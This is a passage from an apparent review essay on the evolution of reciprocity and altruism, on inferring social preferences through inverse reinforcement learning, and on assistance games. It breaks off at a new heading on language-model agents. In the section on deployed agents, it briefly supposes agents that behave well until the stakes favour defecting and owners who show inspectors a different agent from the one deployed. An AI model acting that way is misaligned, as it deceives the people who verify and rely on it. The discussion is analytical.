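In small populations, a player who is willing to punish can do better than the others, even if they can't tell which player it is. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler showed this with a small ultimatum game. Suppose each player proposes once and responds once, and everyone offers 0.1 out of 2. One player rejects such offers, which costs it 0.1. A proposer who meets this player loses 1.9, but the punisher can never meet itself. With ten players, each of the others has a one-in-nine chance of meeting the punisher and so loses 0.21 on average, more than the punisher's 0.1. With 20 players the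 two losses are equal, and in larger populations the punisher does worse.

### When preferences are visible

The result changes if players can see each other's preferences. Suppose a few inequity-averse players enter a selfish population. They defect against selfish partners and get 1 point, but they can cooperate with each other and get 4. If their share is r, they average 1 + 3r, while the selfish players average 1. Reciprocal players who cooperate only with their own kind would do equally well. (Mutual defection is also an equilibrium between two inequity-averse players, and if they play it, they earn no more than anyone else.)

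Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that when players can see each other's preferences, a strategy can be stable only if no other strategy would give everyone a higher payoff if all adopted it. This rules out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

A population of visible reciprocators can still become vulnerable to selfish newcomers. Altruists who always cooperate earn 4 points, just as the reciprocators do, so selection doesn't stop their share from growing by chance. If altruists make up a share *a* of the population, a selfish newcomer gets 6 points from each altruist and 1 from each reciprocator, averaging 1 + 5*a*. This exceeds 4 once altruists are more than three fifths of the population. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) make the general point in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* that newcomers who do no harm themselves can make it possible for harmful ones to invade.

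Sethi and Somanathan (1999), in *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity*, modeled players who give positive weight to the payoffs of sufficiently altruistic players and negative weight to the payoffs of selfish ones. They showed that such players can invade a selfish population even if partners meet at random. Alger and Weibull class this as a model in which players know each other's preferences. The model covers a class of games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and the total of everyone's actions, such as fishing from a shared lake.

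In these games, reciprocators lower the group's total payoff when they are rare, because they mostly meet selfish people, whom they want to hurt. They raise it once they are common enough to mostly meet each other. In the running game, rare reciprocators don't lower the total, because a selfish pair already defects. Sethi and Somanathan argue that reciprocity survives under a wider range of evolutionary conditions than plain altruism or envy does.

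Visibility helps because it lets a preference work as a commitment, and this is true of aggressive preferences as well as kind ones. Suppose two players compete for a prize. If both fight, each loses 1 point. If only one fights, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if neither fights, each gets 2. Two selfish players each fight two thirds of the time and average 0.67 points. A newcomer who visibly always fights gets 4 points from every selfish opponent, because the opponent would rather get 0 than lose 1. Fighters spread until they make up ten thirteenths of the population, at which point everyone averages only 0.15 points.

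Helmut Bester and Werner Güth studied games in which each player chooses a level of effort. In their model, the stable weight for a player to put on the other's payoff is c/2, where c measures how much one player's effort raises the return on the other's. If c is 0.6, the stable weight is 0.3, because an altruist works harder, its partner responds by working harder too, and the altruist ends up with more. If c is −0.6, the weight is −0.3, which is spite. Bester and Güth missed this result because they considered only altruistic and selfish preferences, and two later papers corrected the omission. Alger and Weibull suggest that hunting big game, where hunters' efforts reinforce each other, may have favoured more altruism than gathering scarce food.

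All of this assumes that players see each other's preferences correctly. Alger and Weibull ask why a player wouldn't do better by appearing reciprocal while acting selfishly. One common answer is that some signals, such as blushing, are hard to fake. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* shows that two changes to the original models undermine the conclusion that concern for others can be stable. But the strategies responsible for this result differ from simple utility maximisation in how hard they are to learn and execute, and that difference may affect which agents survive.

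### When players know only their group

Herold (2003), in *Carrot or Stick?*, examined a case between these extremes. Players don't know their partner's preferences, but they know how many players of each type are in their group. Groups regularly break up and re-form at random. In each pair, one player moves first and either cooperates or defects. The second player may then be willing to reward cooperation or punish defection, even though doing so lowers its own payoff.

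For example, suppose the running game is played in turn and each group has three second players. Second players who return cooperation are rewarders, because they give up 2 points to give the first player 4. If one of the three is a rewarder, a first player averages 1.33 points by cooperating and gets 1 point by defecting. So first players cooperate in any group that contains a rewarder.

A rewarder therefore always earns 4 points. A selfish second player earns 6 if at least one of the other two is a rewarder, and 1 if neither is. When rewarders are rare, they earn 4 while nearly every selfish player earns 1, so rewarders spread. As rewarders become common, selfish players more often benefit from first players' trust without rewarding it. The two types earn the same when rewarders make up about 37 percent of second players, and the population stays there.

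Now suppose that no second player returns cooperation, but some are punishers, who respond to defection by giving up half a point to take 2 points from the first player. With one punisher among three second players, the first player still does better by defecting. With two, it does better by cooperating, even though it then gets nothing. A lone punisher therefore loses points without changing the first player's choice, while a second punisher in the group raises its own payoff from 1 to 6. In this example, punishers die out if they start below about 5 percent of second players and take over if they start above that.

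Herold found the same contrast more generally. Rewarders can invade a selfish population but survive only alongside selfish players, whereas punishers either vanish or replace everyone else. Rewarders give up little when few people cooperate, because they seldom have anyone to reward, while punishers give up little when nearly everyone cooperates.

Rewarders also make it easier for punishers to spread, since punishers have to punish less often, and so lose fewer points, in groups that already cooperate. In the example, a rare punisher earns half a point less than its rivals in a selfish population, but only 0.2 points less once rewarders make up 37 percent. Herold shows that rewarders can sometimes help punishers spread and then be displaced by them. In this example, that would lower average payoffs, because people who take each role half the time average 4 points when second players return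 cooperation but 3 when first players cooperate only out of fear of punishment.

These effects depend on small groups. In a large group, one person's preferences seldom change what the first players do.

### When like meets like

People tend to interact with relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who are also most likely to share their preferences. Alger and Weibull studied what happens when preferences are private but newcomers meet each other more often than chance would suggest. They measure this with an index of assortativity, σ, the probability that a very rare newcomer's partner is also a newcomer. It is 0 if partners meet at random and 1/2 for siblings who each take their values from one of their two parents.

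In another of their examples, business students form partnerships, half of them between classmates. A new course changes the ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, which makes σ about 0.2.

Write π(y, x) for the material payoff from playing y against someone who plays x. If residents play x and a few newcomers play y, the newcomers average

(1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y)

The residents are safe if nothing a newcomer could play would bring it more than they earn themselves. Alger and Weibull found a preference that achieves this. They call someone who has it *homo moralis*, and its utility from playing x against y is

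(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The first part is the agent's actual payoff, and the second is what it would get if the other player acted the same way, an idea they compare to Kant's ethics. The moral weight κ lies between 0 and 1. If κ equals σ, the formula equals the newcomers' average payoff. The residents are then already playing what would be best for a newcomer, so a newcomer can do no better than they do.

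According to the theorem, a moral weight equal to σ is stable against all preferences that lead to different behaviour, as long as *homo moralis* has a single best reply to its own equilibrium play. A preference that leads residents to one particular way of playing is unstable if *homo moralis* with this weight would never play that way and newcomers can have a wide enough range of preferences.

In the running game, *homo moralis* has these utilities:

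| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 4κ |
| **Defect** | 6 − 5κ | 1 |

It cooperates with a cooperator if κ is at least 2/5, and with a defector if κ is at least 1/4. If we replace κ with σ, the table also shows how well newcomers would do. Defectors who enter a cooperative population average 6 − 5σ, so they fail if σ is above 2/5. Cooperators who enter a population of defectors average 4σ, so they succeed if σ is above 1/4.

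These thresholds assume that players must choose one action or the other. If they can also randomise, a player with a moral weight of 0.45 would rather defect occasionally than always cooperate. Defecting with a small probability d gains it 2d against a cooperator, and if both players did this, each would lose about 2d. The loss outweighs the gain only if κ is above 1/2. By similar arithmetic, *homo moralis* always defects in equilibrium if κ is 1/5 or less. Between 1/5 and 1/2, it cooperates with probability

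(5κ − 1) / (1 + κ)

which is one half when κ is 1/3. The siblings would therefore cooperate fully in the running game, while the business partners, whose σ is just under 0.2, would always defect.

*Homo moralis* is not reciprocal. Like the fixed altruist, it needs a lower weight to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. The theorem therefore shows how private unselfishness can survive, but it does not specifically support reciprocity. It also leaves out preferences like those in Rabin's model, where utility depends on what players believe about each other.

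The stable moral weight can differ between interactions. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be moral within the family and quite selfish in the market. If people can recognise each other's groups, and new values spread within a single group, the model predicts some morality within groups and none between them.

### Morality or altruism?

Akdeniz and colleagues published a counterexample to the theorem. Two players each choose an effort. The benefit to both depends mostly on the larger effort, and each player loses the square of its own effort. With σ at 1/2, *homo moralis* chooses an effort of 1.5 and earns 3.75. A newcomer who chooses 1.45 or 1.55 with equal probability earns about 3.7512. The newcomer gains because two such players often choose different efforts, and both then benefit from the larger one.

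The researchers called this a "relatively minor failure" and showed how to repair it. The original proof relies on a lemma that requires concave utility functions, but the theorem doesn't require this of newcomers' preferences. Restricting the theorem to newcomers who meet this condition in equilibrium rules out the counterexample.

In a later paper, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) argue that the theorem's definition of stability has a loophole, and no longer say that the theorem fails. The definition requires a preference to beat newcomers in every equilibrium, so a preference passes automatically when there is no equilibrium.

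They tried to close the loophole by letting players randomise in two different ways. In the first version, *homo moralis* sometimes behaves differently from an altruist who gives the other's payoff the same weight, but altruists can then invade. In the second, nobody can invade *homo moralis*, but every equilibrium between two of them is also an equilibrium between two such altruists.

The running game fits the second version. When two altruists with weight λ both randomise in equilibrium, each cooperates with probability (5λ − 1)/(1 + λ), as does *homo moralis* with moral weight λ. The theorem is therefore much better evidence that matching can sustain unselfishness than that this unselfishness will be moral rather than altruistic.

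Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that these conditions explain human morality. People behave morally towards strangers, with whom they have no special tendency to share values. Humans are also unusually good at working out what others want, so it is especially odd to assume that their preferences are private.

### Evolving the rewards of learning agents

Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested similar ideas on reinforcement-learning agents in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019). They trained a population of 50 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or Harvest. Each agent's reward was its own points plus an intrinsic reward from a small neural network. The network's input was a running total of every player's points, in which older points counted for less. The agents learned their policies during play, while a slower evolutionary process copied and altered the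 reward networks of the agents that scored the most points.

When groups formed at random and each agent had its own reward network, the agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without reward networks, whose total reward was about zero. In Harvest, they did only moderately better. The networks tended to evolve toward selfishness, as the theory predicts for private preferences and random matching.

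Two changes led to cooperation. One was to group agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators mostly played with each other. This grouping had no effect unless the agents also had reward networks. In Harvest, the researchers counted an agent as cooperative if it earned less than the group average, but this would also count agents that were merely bad at finding apples.

The other change kept the random groups but gave all five players the same reward network. The policies still evolved according to each agent's own points, but the reward networks evolved according to the group's total. These agents did about as well as the sorted ones and as Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed inequity-averse agents. In Cleanup, a network that rewarded an agent when other agents were rewarded was enough, but Harvest seemed to need a more complex function, perhaps to discourage overharvesting.

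The shared network succeeds partly because agents with prosocial rewards never play in the same group as agents with selfish rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that prosocial agents can withstand selfish ones. Both changes also need someone to run the population, either to measure cooperativeness honestly or to hand out the reward networks.

### What this suggests about deployed agents

The economists' models describe people and other animals, so applying them to AI agents that companies deploy is an inference. The equivalent of evolution would be owners switching to whichever agents earn them the most. The survival of reciprocal agents would then depend on whether others could verify that they were reciprocal, how easily selfish agents could pretend to be, and which agents met each other.

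Verification is in some ways easier for software than for people, because an inspector can read a reward function or test an agent in thousands of simulated games. But a trained agent may not behave as its reward function suggests, and an owner can show the inspector one agent and deploy another. An agent's record of past dealings is harder to replace, but it takes time to build, and an agent can behave well until the stakes are high enough to make defecting worthwhile.

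In the running game, faking makes it harder for reciprocal agents to earn more than selfish ones. Suppose reciprocal agents cooperate with every agent that looks reciprocal and defect against the rest, and a selfish agent passes as reciprocal with probability f. If reciprocal agents make up a share r of the population, they earn more than selfish ones only if r is greater than f/(3 − 4f). They need a share of more than about 4 percent when selfish agents pass 10 percent of the time, 17 percent when they pass 30 percent of the time, and 50 percent when they pass half the time. If selfish agents pass 60 percent of the time or more, reciprocal agents can't earn more than them at any share.

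A marketplace might be unable to identify individual agents but still publish the share of them that return cooperation. Herold's results suggest that publishing that share would help reciprocal agents in small markets, where one more reciprocal agent could noticeably change how others behave, but would not help them much in large markets.

Deployed agents also differ from newcomers in the models because a company can update all the copies of an agent at once. Suppose a company's agents make up a tenth of a market in which partners meet at random and everyone defects, earning 1 point each. If an update made the company's agents always cooperate, their average would fall to 0.4 points, and they would need to make up more than a quarter of the market to average more than 1. But if they could recognise each other and cooperated only among themselves, they would average 1.3 points with just a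 tenth of the market.

Other companies could do the same, and the market might end up with agents that cooperate with their own copies and defect against all other agents. An agent that also cooperated with any outsider it could verify as reciprocal would earn just as much in that market, and it would earn more as soon as a second company deployed an agent of the same kind.

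## What does inverse reinforcement learning miss when people care about one another?

A machine built to help people has to work out what they want, much as a reciprocal agent has to work out whether its partners are reciprocal too. The standard method for inferring what people want from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms in 2000. An IRL program starts with a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy.

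### Working backwards from behaviour

In an essay on using IRL to learn human values, Steinhardt and Evans describe the usual set-up. The program starts with the possible states, the possible actions, how each action changes the state, and a record of what one person did in each state. For each candidate reward function, it calculates how likely someone pursuing that reward would be to act as recorded, and it favours the candidates that make the record most likely.

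People make mistakes, so these programs usually assume some randomness. The most common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that

probability of an action ∝ exp(b × expected utility of the action)

where b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With b at 0, the choices are random, and as b grows, the person almost always picks the best action.

Suppose Ann cooperates in a single round of the running example, knowing that Bob will cooperate, and b is 1. A selfish Ann would compare 4 points for cooperating with 6 for defecting, and would cooperate 12 percent of the time. An Ann with an altruism weight of 1 would compare 8 with 6 and cooperate 88 percent of the time. Seeing her cooperate once therefore multiplies the odds that she is this altruistic, rather than selfish, by about seven.

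Many reward functions fit any record of a person's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with whatever the person does. A suitable bonus for entering a state, offset by a penalty for leaving it, changes the reward function without changing the best policy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that the problem is worse if the program also has to learn how people make mistakes. Even if it favours simpler explanations, the program then can't rule out from behaviour alone that a person is trying to get as little of what they want as possible.

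IRL doesn't assume that people are selfish, since a reward function can depend on anything recorded in the state, including Bob's points. But the usual set-up has a single demonstrator and treats everyone else as part of the environment, as a naive learner does. Whether the program can discover concern for others depends on what the designer chose to record in the state.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used IRL to learn concern for others from real people. They had 300 adults in the United States play a cooking game in which one chef had a much shorter walk to the onions than the other. The chef with the short walk could pass onions across a counter, at the cost of time for making soup. In the first round, participants who identified as Latino passed 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and those who identified as White passed 0.14. (The groups also differed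 in other ways, such as the share of women, and everyone received a flat fee, so helping cost points but no money.)

The researchers trained a separate reward function on each group's first round, then reused parts of these functions in a new problem about donating money. On a scale where an agent's having money is valued at 1, the agent trained on Latino participants valued the other agent's having money at 0.27, and the agent trained on White participants valued it at 0.08. These numbers work much like altruism weights.

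In the second round, all participants had the long walk, and a computer-controlled chef either helped them or didn't. In the third round, they were back on the easy side. Those who had received help now shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the others shared about as many as before. Those who shared more may have been returning a favour or copying an example. Either way, the learned reward functions can't represent the change, because Oliveira and colleagues used only first-round data, and none of the 18 numbers they gave the program recorded past help. An agent with such a reward would treat a partner the same way whether or not that partner had helped it before.

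### One act, several motives

Suppose a program observes Ann and Bob cooperating round after round in the running game. The stakes are small enough for Rabin's reciprocal players to cooperate. Ann might be an altruist, dislike being ahead, or want to repay Bob's kindness. She might also be selfish and patient, and cooperate only because she would lose more later by defecting than she would gain now. All four motives produce the same record, but they lead to different choices when her situation changes.

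| Ann's motive | Last round with Bob | New partner who is forced to cooperate | New partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism weight above 1/2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Inequity aversion, β above 1/3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Reciprocal preference | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Selfish long-run plan | Defects | Defects | Defects |

(In the last round, Ann knows that it is the last but Bob doesn't, so she still expects him to cooperate. She meets each new partner only once and knows what the partner will do.)

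Watching the same pair for longer doesn't help, because none of the events in the table ever happens. A more precise likelihood doesn't help either. With b at 1, an inequity-averse Ann whose β is 0.6 would cooperate with a cooperator 83 percent of the time, and an altruistic Ann would do so 88 percent of the time, so one act barely changes the odds between the two. The program needs observations of Ann with other partners, or in a round that she knows is the last.

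One response is to keep all the explanations for a choice open. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* models how observers interpret a single decision to cooperate or defect in Split or Steal, a game where a player can try to take the whole pot. The model includes both parts of Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, and it infers combinations of preferences and beliefs. Inferring both matters because someone may steal out of greed, or out of fear that the other player is about to. A machine that keeps several explanations open can represent its uncertainty, but it still needs new evidence to choose between them.

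### Watching the same person in different company

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out when a change of partners is enough. They call what an agent wants for itself its intrinsic reward. (Elsewhere in this literature, the phrase means a term that a designer adds.) Each agent then maximises

own intrinsic reward + λ × average intrinsic reward of the others in its group

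Here λ is the altruism weight, and a negative λ means spite. If every agent has a λ of −1, the game is zero-sum. If all n agents in a group have a λ of n − 1, they all have the same total reward, as in a common-payoff game. The program has to infer each agent's λ and intrinsic reward.

A cook who always leaves the only pot to a colleague shows why one group isn't enough. The colleague values the pot at 1 point. The cook may value it at 0.2 and have a λ of 0.5, so leaving it is worth 0.5 to her. But she would also leave it if she cared nothing for her colleague and valued cooking at −0.1 because she disliked it.

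She is then paired with a colleague who values the pot at only 0.2. If she is an altruist, leaving it is worth 0.1 to her and using it is worth 0.2, so she starts to cook, but if she dislikes cooking, she still leaves it. The program also has to infer from behaviour how much each colleague values the pot, so it needs observations of the colleagues in different company as well.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version of this. With a single group, intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous even if the program is given everyone's altruism level. But from observations of each agent in two suitable groups, it can identify every λ exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Two groups are suitable if the agent's partners affect the results of its actions in sufficiently different ways in the two groups. Once this condition holds, not knowing the altruism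 levels adds no further ambiguity. For a two-player game, three agents who play in all three possible pairs can be enough.

The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the agents' policies and an equilibrium in which each agent makes Boltzmann-rational choices given what the others do. Real data are limited, and the condition on groups is hard to check, so the researchers developed two practical methods. The first proposes rewards, calculates the equilibrium they would lead to, and compares it with the recorded actions. The second estimates the agents' policies, then looks for rewards under which each policy is close to a sensible response to the others. The second method requires much less computation and doesn't need the agents to be exactly in equilibrium.

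They tested both methods on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, using four agents, which can form four different groups of three. They compared the results with those of two earlier methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, which they adapted to estimate altruism but which can learn from only one group. Every method got the same total amount of data. In the table, random guessing would give an error of 1.

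| Method | Groups observed | Error in estimated altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first | 4 | 0.024 |
| Policies first | 1 | 0.352 |
| Equilibrium fitting | 4 | 0.040 |
| Equilibrium fitting | 1 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | 1 | 3.313 |

MAAIRL did worse than guessing. The number of groups explains only part of the gap, since equilibrium fitting scored 0.059 using one group, as the earlier methods did. The researchers' methods also used the data better. Their four-player games give stronger evidence for using several groups, because all their methods did poorly with one group and much better with five.

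Their second experiment shows what can happen when a machine gets people's motives wrong. Three simulated chefs worked in a small kitchen, two per shift. One got a reward for delivering meals, one for cooking them and one for both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with a λ between −0.25 and 0. They could get in each other's way, for instance by blocking the pot. Each method estimated the chefs' rewards from 1,000 shifts. The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI assistant that pursued the inferred rewards, and chose how altruistic it would be towards the remaining chef.

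With data from all three pairs of chefs, the policies-first method produced an assistant that had almost the same effect on its partner as an assistant given the true rewards, at every level of altruism. The average error in the partner's results was 0.025, compared with 0.33 when the method had data from only one pair and 0.45 with MAMQL. Making the MAMQL assistant more altruistic didn't make its partner better off, and sometimes made the partner worse off, because the assistant was acting on the wrong rewards for its partner.

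A program that separated what the chefs wanted from how they treated each other could produce a kind assistant, even though the chefs never showed any kindness. This result also counters a common worry about IRL, that a machine which learns from selfish people will be selfish.

### When concern depends on the partner

The theorem assumes that an agent is equally altruistic with every partner, which excludes reciprocity. The method relies on this assumption because it infers altruism by changing the agent's partners, and a reciprocal agent's concern for others may change when its partners do.

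Suppose Ann plays single rounds of the running game, half with Bob, who always cooperates, and half with Carl, who always defects. She knows what each will do, so she cooperates with Bob and defects against Carl. A program that knows the payoffs fits a fixed altruism weight to her choices, using a Boltzmann model with b at 1. The best-fitting weight is about 0.26, which predicts that Ann cooperates with Bob 28 percent of the time and with Carl 58 percent of the time. Every other positive weight also wrongly predicts that she cooperates more with Carl than with Bob. If the program can also adjust b, then for any weight of zero or more, the best fit treats Ann's choices as coin tosses.

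A more flexible reward function could fit her choices by rewarding cooperation with Bob and penalizing cooperation with Carl. But it wouldn't predict how she would treat Dana, whom she has never met.

Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge the limitation and suggest letting altruism depend on the history of play in future work. They also assume that agents already know one another's intrinsic rewards, because otherwise the agents' behaviour would change as they learned about each other. Reciprocity usually involves this kind of learning.

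The "Bayesian Reciprocator" in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* comes closest to replacing the fixed weight. This agent infers other players' utility functions from their actions, then gives each player's payoff a weight that grows with its belief that the player cooperates in the same way it does. As in Levine's earlier model, altruism depends on an estimate of the other player's character. If the weight equalled the belief, the agent would cooperate in the running game with a player it expected to cooperate once the belief reached one half. Each defection would lower the belief, so a persistent defector would lose the agent's help.

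The Bayesian Reciprocator models how a player might decide. Using it in IRL would be harder, because a program watching two such players would have to infer what each believes about the other as well as what each wants. The program could easily mistake a generous player who thinks poorly of its partner for a selfish one.

Another approach is to include other people's behaviour in the state. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated common-fund games. The state was the average contribution of the other group members, so the inferred reward for contributing could be higher when others gave more. They also let each person switch between two reward functions, which they interpreted as intentions to cooperate and to defect.

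About a fifth of the participants were "Switchers", who changed intention almost every other round. Earlier studies had mostly treated such people as confused or left them unclassified. Switchers made up 41 percent of people in 7-round games but none in 30-round games, perhaps because people settle on a strategy when they have more time. Switchers also responded less than other participants did to what others gave. A single defection may therefore not be worth punishing, since the person may soon cooperate again.

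This model can represent someone who gives more when others do, but it can't identify their reason. In 10-round games, one group of people contributed a lot at first and stopped towards the end. Hausladen and colleagues connect them with far-sighted free-riders, who contribute early to keep others contributing and then take advantage of them. Such a person has the same selfish aim throughout, yet the model would describe them as cooperative at first and uncooperative later. Distinguishing them from a reciprocator who lost faith in the group would require data on what they do in a last round when everyone else is still contributing.

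### A machine that wants only what you want

Much of the interest in IRL comes from Russell's proposal to use it to make AI systems pursue human values. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned this into a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or an assistance game. A person and a machine act together, and both get the person's reward, which only the person knows at first.

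The shared reward changes how the person and the machine should behave. In ordinary IRL, the person acts as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game the person has a reason to teach, and may act inefficiently to show the machine more clearly what matters. The machine has a reason to find out what the person wants before it acts.

An assistance game involves extreme, one-way altruism, because the machine gives the person's payoff all the weight and has no payoff of its own. If it played the running game with a selfish Ann, it would cooperate and she would defect, giving her 6 points and the machine none. This is the best possible result if the machine's points don't matter to anyone.

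This does more harm when Ann sends the machine to play against Bob. The machine is completely unselfish towards Ann, but because it acts on her preferences, it is exactly as selfish towards Bob as she is. If she is selfish, it defects. If her altruism weight is above one half and the machine has inferred it correctly, it cooperates. Two selfish owners with perfect assistants therefore face the original dilemma again and get 1 point each.

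### Several people to serve

A machine could instead serve Ann and Bob together. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* studies machines that learn from several people and then try to maximise a combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of the worst-off person. The people no longer share the machine's goal, because each wants to maximise their own reward. Each may therefore have a reason to mislead the machine about what that reward is.

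Suppose five people each show a machine which of three options they like best. The machine then repeats the most popular one, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Ann values option A at 0.6, B at 0.4 and C at 0. Two of the others choose B and two choose C. If Ann honestly chooses A, she gets 0.6 immediately, but B and C tie, so she gets only 0.2 on average each time the machine acts. If she pretends to prefer B, she gets 0.4 immediately and 0.4 each time the machine acts. By pretending, she loses 0.2 once but gains an average of 0.2 each time the machine acts.

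A better voting rule wouldn't solve the problem in general. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* applies a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. The theorem covers methods that don't involve chance and that give each person a best way to behave regardless of what the others do. If the demonstrations matter little compared with what the machine does later, such a method must either let one person decide or have at most two possible outcomes.

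The same work tested a machine that pooled two simulated people's routes through a small grid and used IRL to infer a single reward. The second person did best by taking the route they preferred when their interests overlapped with the first person's, but when the first person wanted something quite different, the second did better by distorting their route to pull the machine's estimate in their favour.

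Lying has a partial remedy, because people bear the consequences of their own demonstrations. In the example, Ann would gain nothing by pretending if she had to demonstrate at least as often as the machine later acted. Requiring more demonstrations therefore reduces lying, but people then spend more time doing the job the machine was meant to do for them.

If people care about each other, they have less reason to mislead the machine. At an altruism weight of 1, Ann wants to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, which is also the machine's objective. But if the machine adds up people's utilities, their concern for others can lead it to choose a smaller total payoff. Suppose a prize is worth 10 points to Ann and 8 to Bob. Bob is selfish and Ann has an altruism weight of 1/2. If Ann gets the prize, her utility is 10 and Bob's is 0, for a total of 10. If Bob gets it, his utility is 8 and hers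 is 4, for a total of 12, so the machine gives the prize to Bob.

Ann would rather have kept the prize, which was worth more to her than to Bob. She loses it because the machine counted Bob's payoff once for him and again, at half weight, for her. Under this method, people who care about others would systematically lose out to people who don't. The machine can avoid this by adding up only what people want for themselves, but then it has to separate that from their concern for others, as Villin and Dimitrakakis try to do. Leaving out that concern also has a drawback, since a parent who asks for help for a child may want the machine to help the child.

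### Wrong models and missing norms

Steinhardt and Evans think inverse reinforcement learning is promising but warn that it fails when the program has a wrong model of the person. The program may wrongly assume that the person could have taken some action or knew some fact. If someone walks to a café that has just closed, a program that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they like walking. In social settings, a program that makes these errors would classify people as kind when they had no choice but to help, and as callous when they didn't notice that anyone needed help.

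Long-term plans make it even harder to infer what people want. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A program that infers the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time. Similarly, if a selfish player cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, a program that infers the player is an altruist will be right 99 percent of the time. Its one error comes in the only round that could reveal the player's motive. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a program has correctly inferred what people want.

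Steinhardt and Evans show in a simulation that giving the program a better model can work. Alice puts off a task until the last of nine days. After six days, a standard program assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. A program that allows for procrastination never does. A designer could likewise include reciprocity and long-run plans among the possible explanations for cooperation. The program would then be less likely to assign a high probability to a wrong explanation, but it would need more varied evidence to distinguish between them.

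Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object to the form of the reward function. Their main example amounts to an agent that should keep walking back and forth along a row of three rooms, so the right move in the middle room depends on which side it came from. If the reward depends only on where the agent is, what it does and where it ends up, always making the same move in the middle room is at least as good as anything else. An agent that does this breaks the rule half the time. Returning favours has the same structure, because the right response to Bob today depends on what he did yesterday.

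The usual fix, as with Rabin's preferences, is to add the relevant history to the state. Arnold and colleagues reply that some norms depend on events much further in the past. If the state contained a person's entire history, no state would occur twice and the program couldn't generalise. Someone has to decide which parts of the past matter morally, and IRL doesn't do that. This objection is strongest against a program that is supposed to discover morality unaided, and much weaker if the designer already knows that favours and injuries matter and records them.

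Arnold and colleagues also argue that people judge actions by intentions, reasons and available alternatives, which a record of behaviour often leaves out. They would rather state norms in a logical language and let the machine maximise reward only among the actions that best satisfy those norms. A person could then inspect and correct the norms, or teach new ones by talking to the machine. The machine could also learn some norms from observation, by inferring a rule about sequences of actions instead of a reward.

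Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and question whether preferences are the right target. They argue that aligning a machine with a person's "reward function" treats the person's preferences as fixed, complete, independent of context and asocial. There is experimental evidence against at least two of these assumptions, that preferences are fixed and that they are asocial. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2024), participants accepted or rejected ultimatum-game offers on behalf of another person, who told them after each choice which response he or she would have preferred. Some participants acted for a person who wanted to reject even offers that unfairly favoured that person. Afterwards, these participants were more likely than before to reject such offers themselves, at their own expense.

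A model in which participants inferred how much the other person disliked being behind and being ahead also fitted their learning better than one in which they merely learned which response to give to each offer. People apparently use something like IRL to learn others' social preferences, and their own preferences change as they do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these norms. The behavior of Ann's assistant would then depend both on how selfish she is and on what rule for assistants she and Bob would both accept. Ann and Bob would both gain from a rule that made their assistants cooperate with each other.

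A defender of preference inference can answer that preferences may depend on context and on other people, as they do in Rabin's model, so the criticism applies more to the simple reward functions that programs use today than to preferences as such. Negotiation would still require finding out what people want, and people would still have reasons to misrepresent it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, is sympathetic to the critique but warns that if communities have to articulate their own norms, those without the institutions to do so could end up with machines that serve them badly.

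## Do language-model agents start from self-interest?

Unlike the learners in earlier experiments, a language model does not start with random behaviour or a reward designed for the game. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge body of human text, which includes favours, feuds, bargains and textbook accounts of the prisoner's dilemma. They then train it further on rewards, few of which relate to games. Trivedi and colleagues object that nothing in this process adapts to the model, because the text and the reward models that score its answers are both fixed.

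A researcher can ask a language model to play a game for which nobody has given it a selfish or reciprocal reward. How it plays must be found by experiment, much as it is with people. Experimenters also face the main difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, which is that the same action can fit several motives.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, an early set of experiments, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games with a fixed number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 always defected after its partner had defected once, so the partner could never recover from a mistake. GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game like Rabin's evening out, where it failed to take turns between the two events. Its play changed when the researchers told it more about the other player or asked it to predict the other's move before choosing.

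### Longer reasoning and smaller contributions

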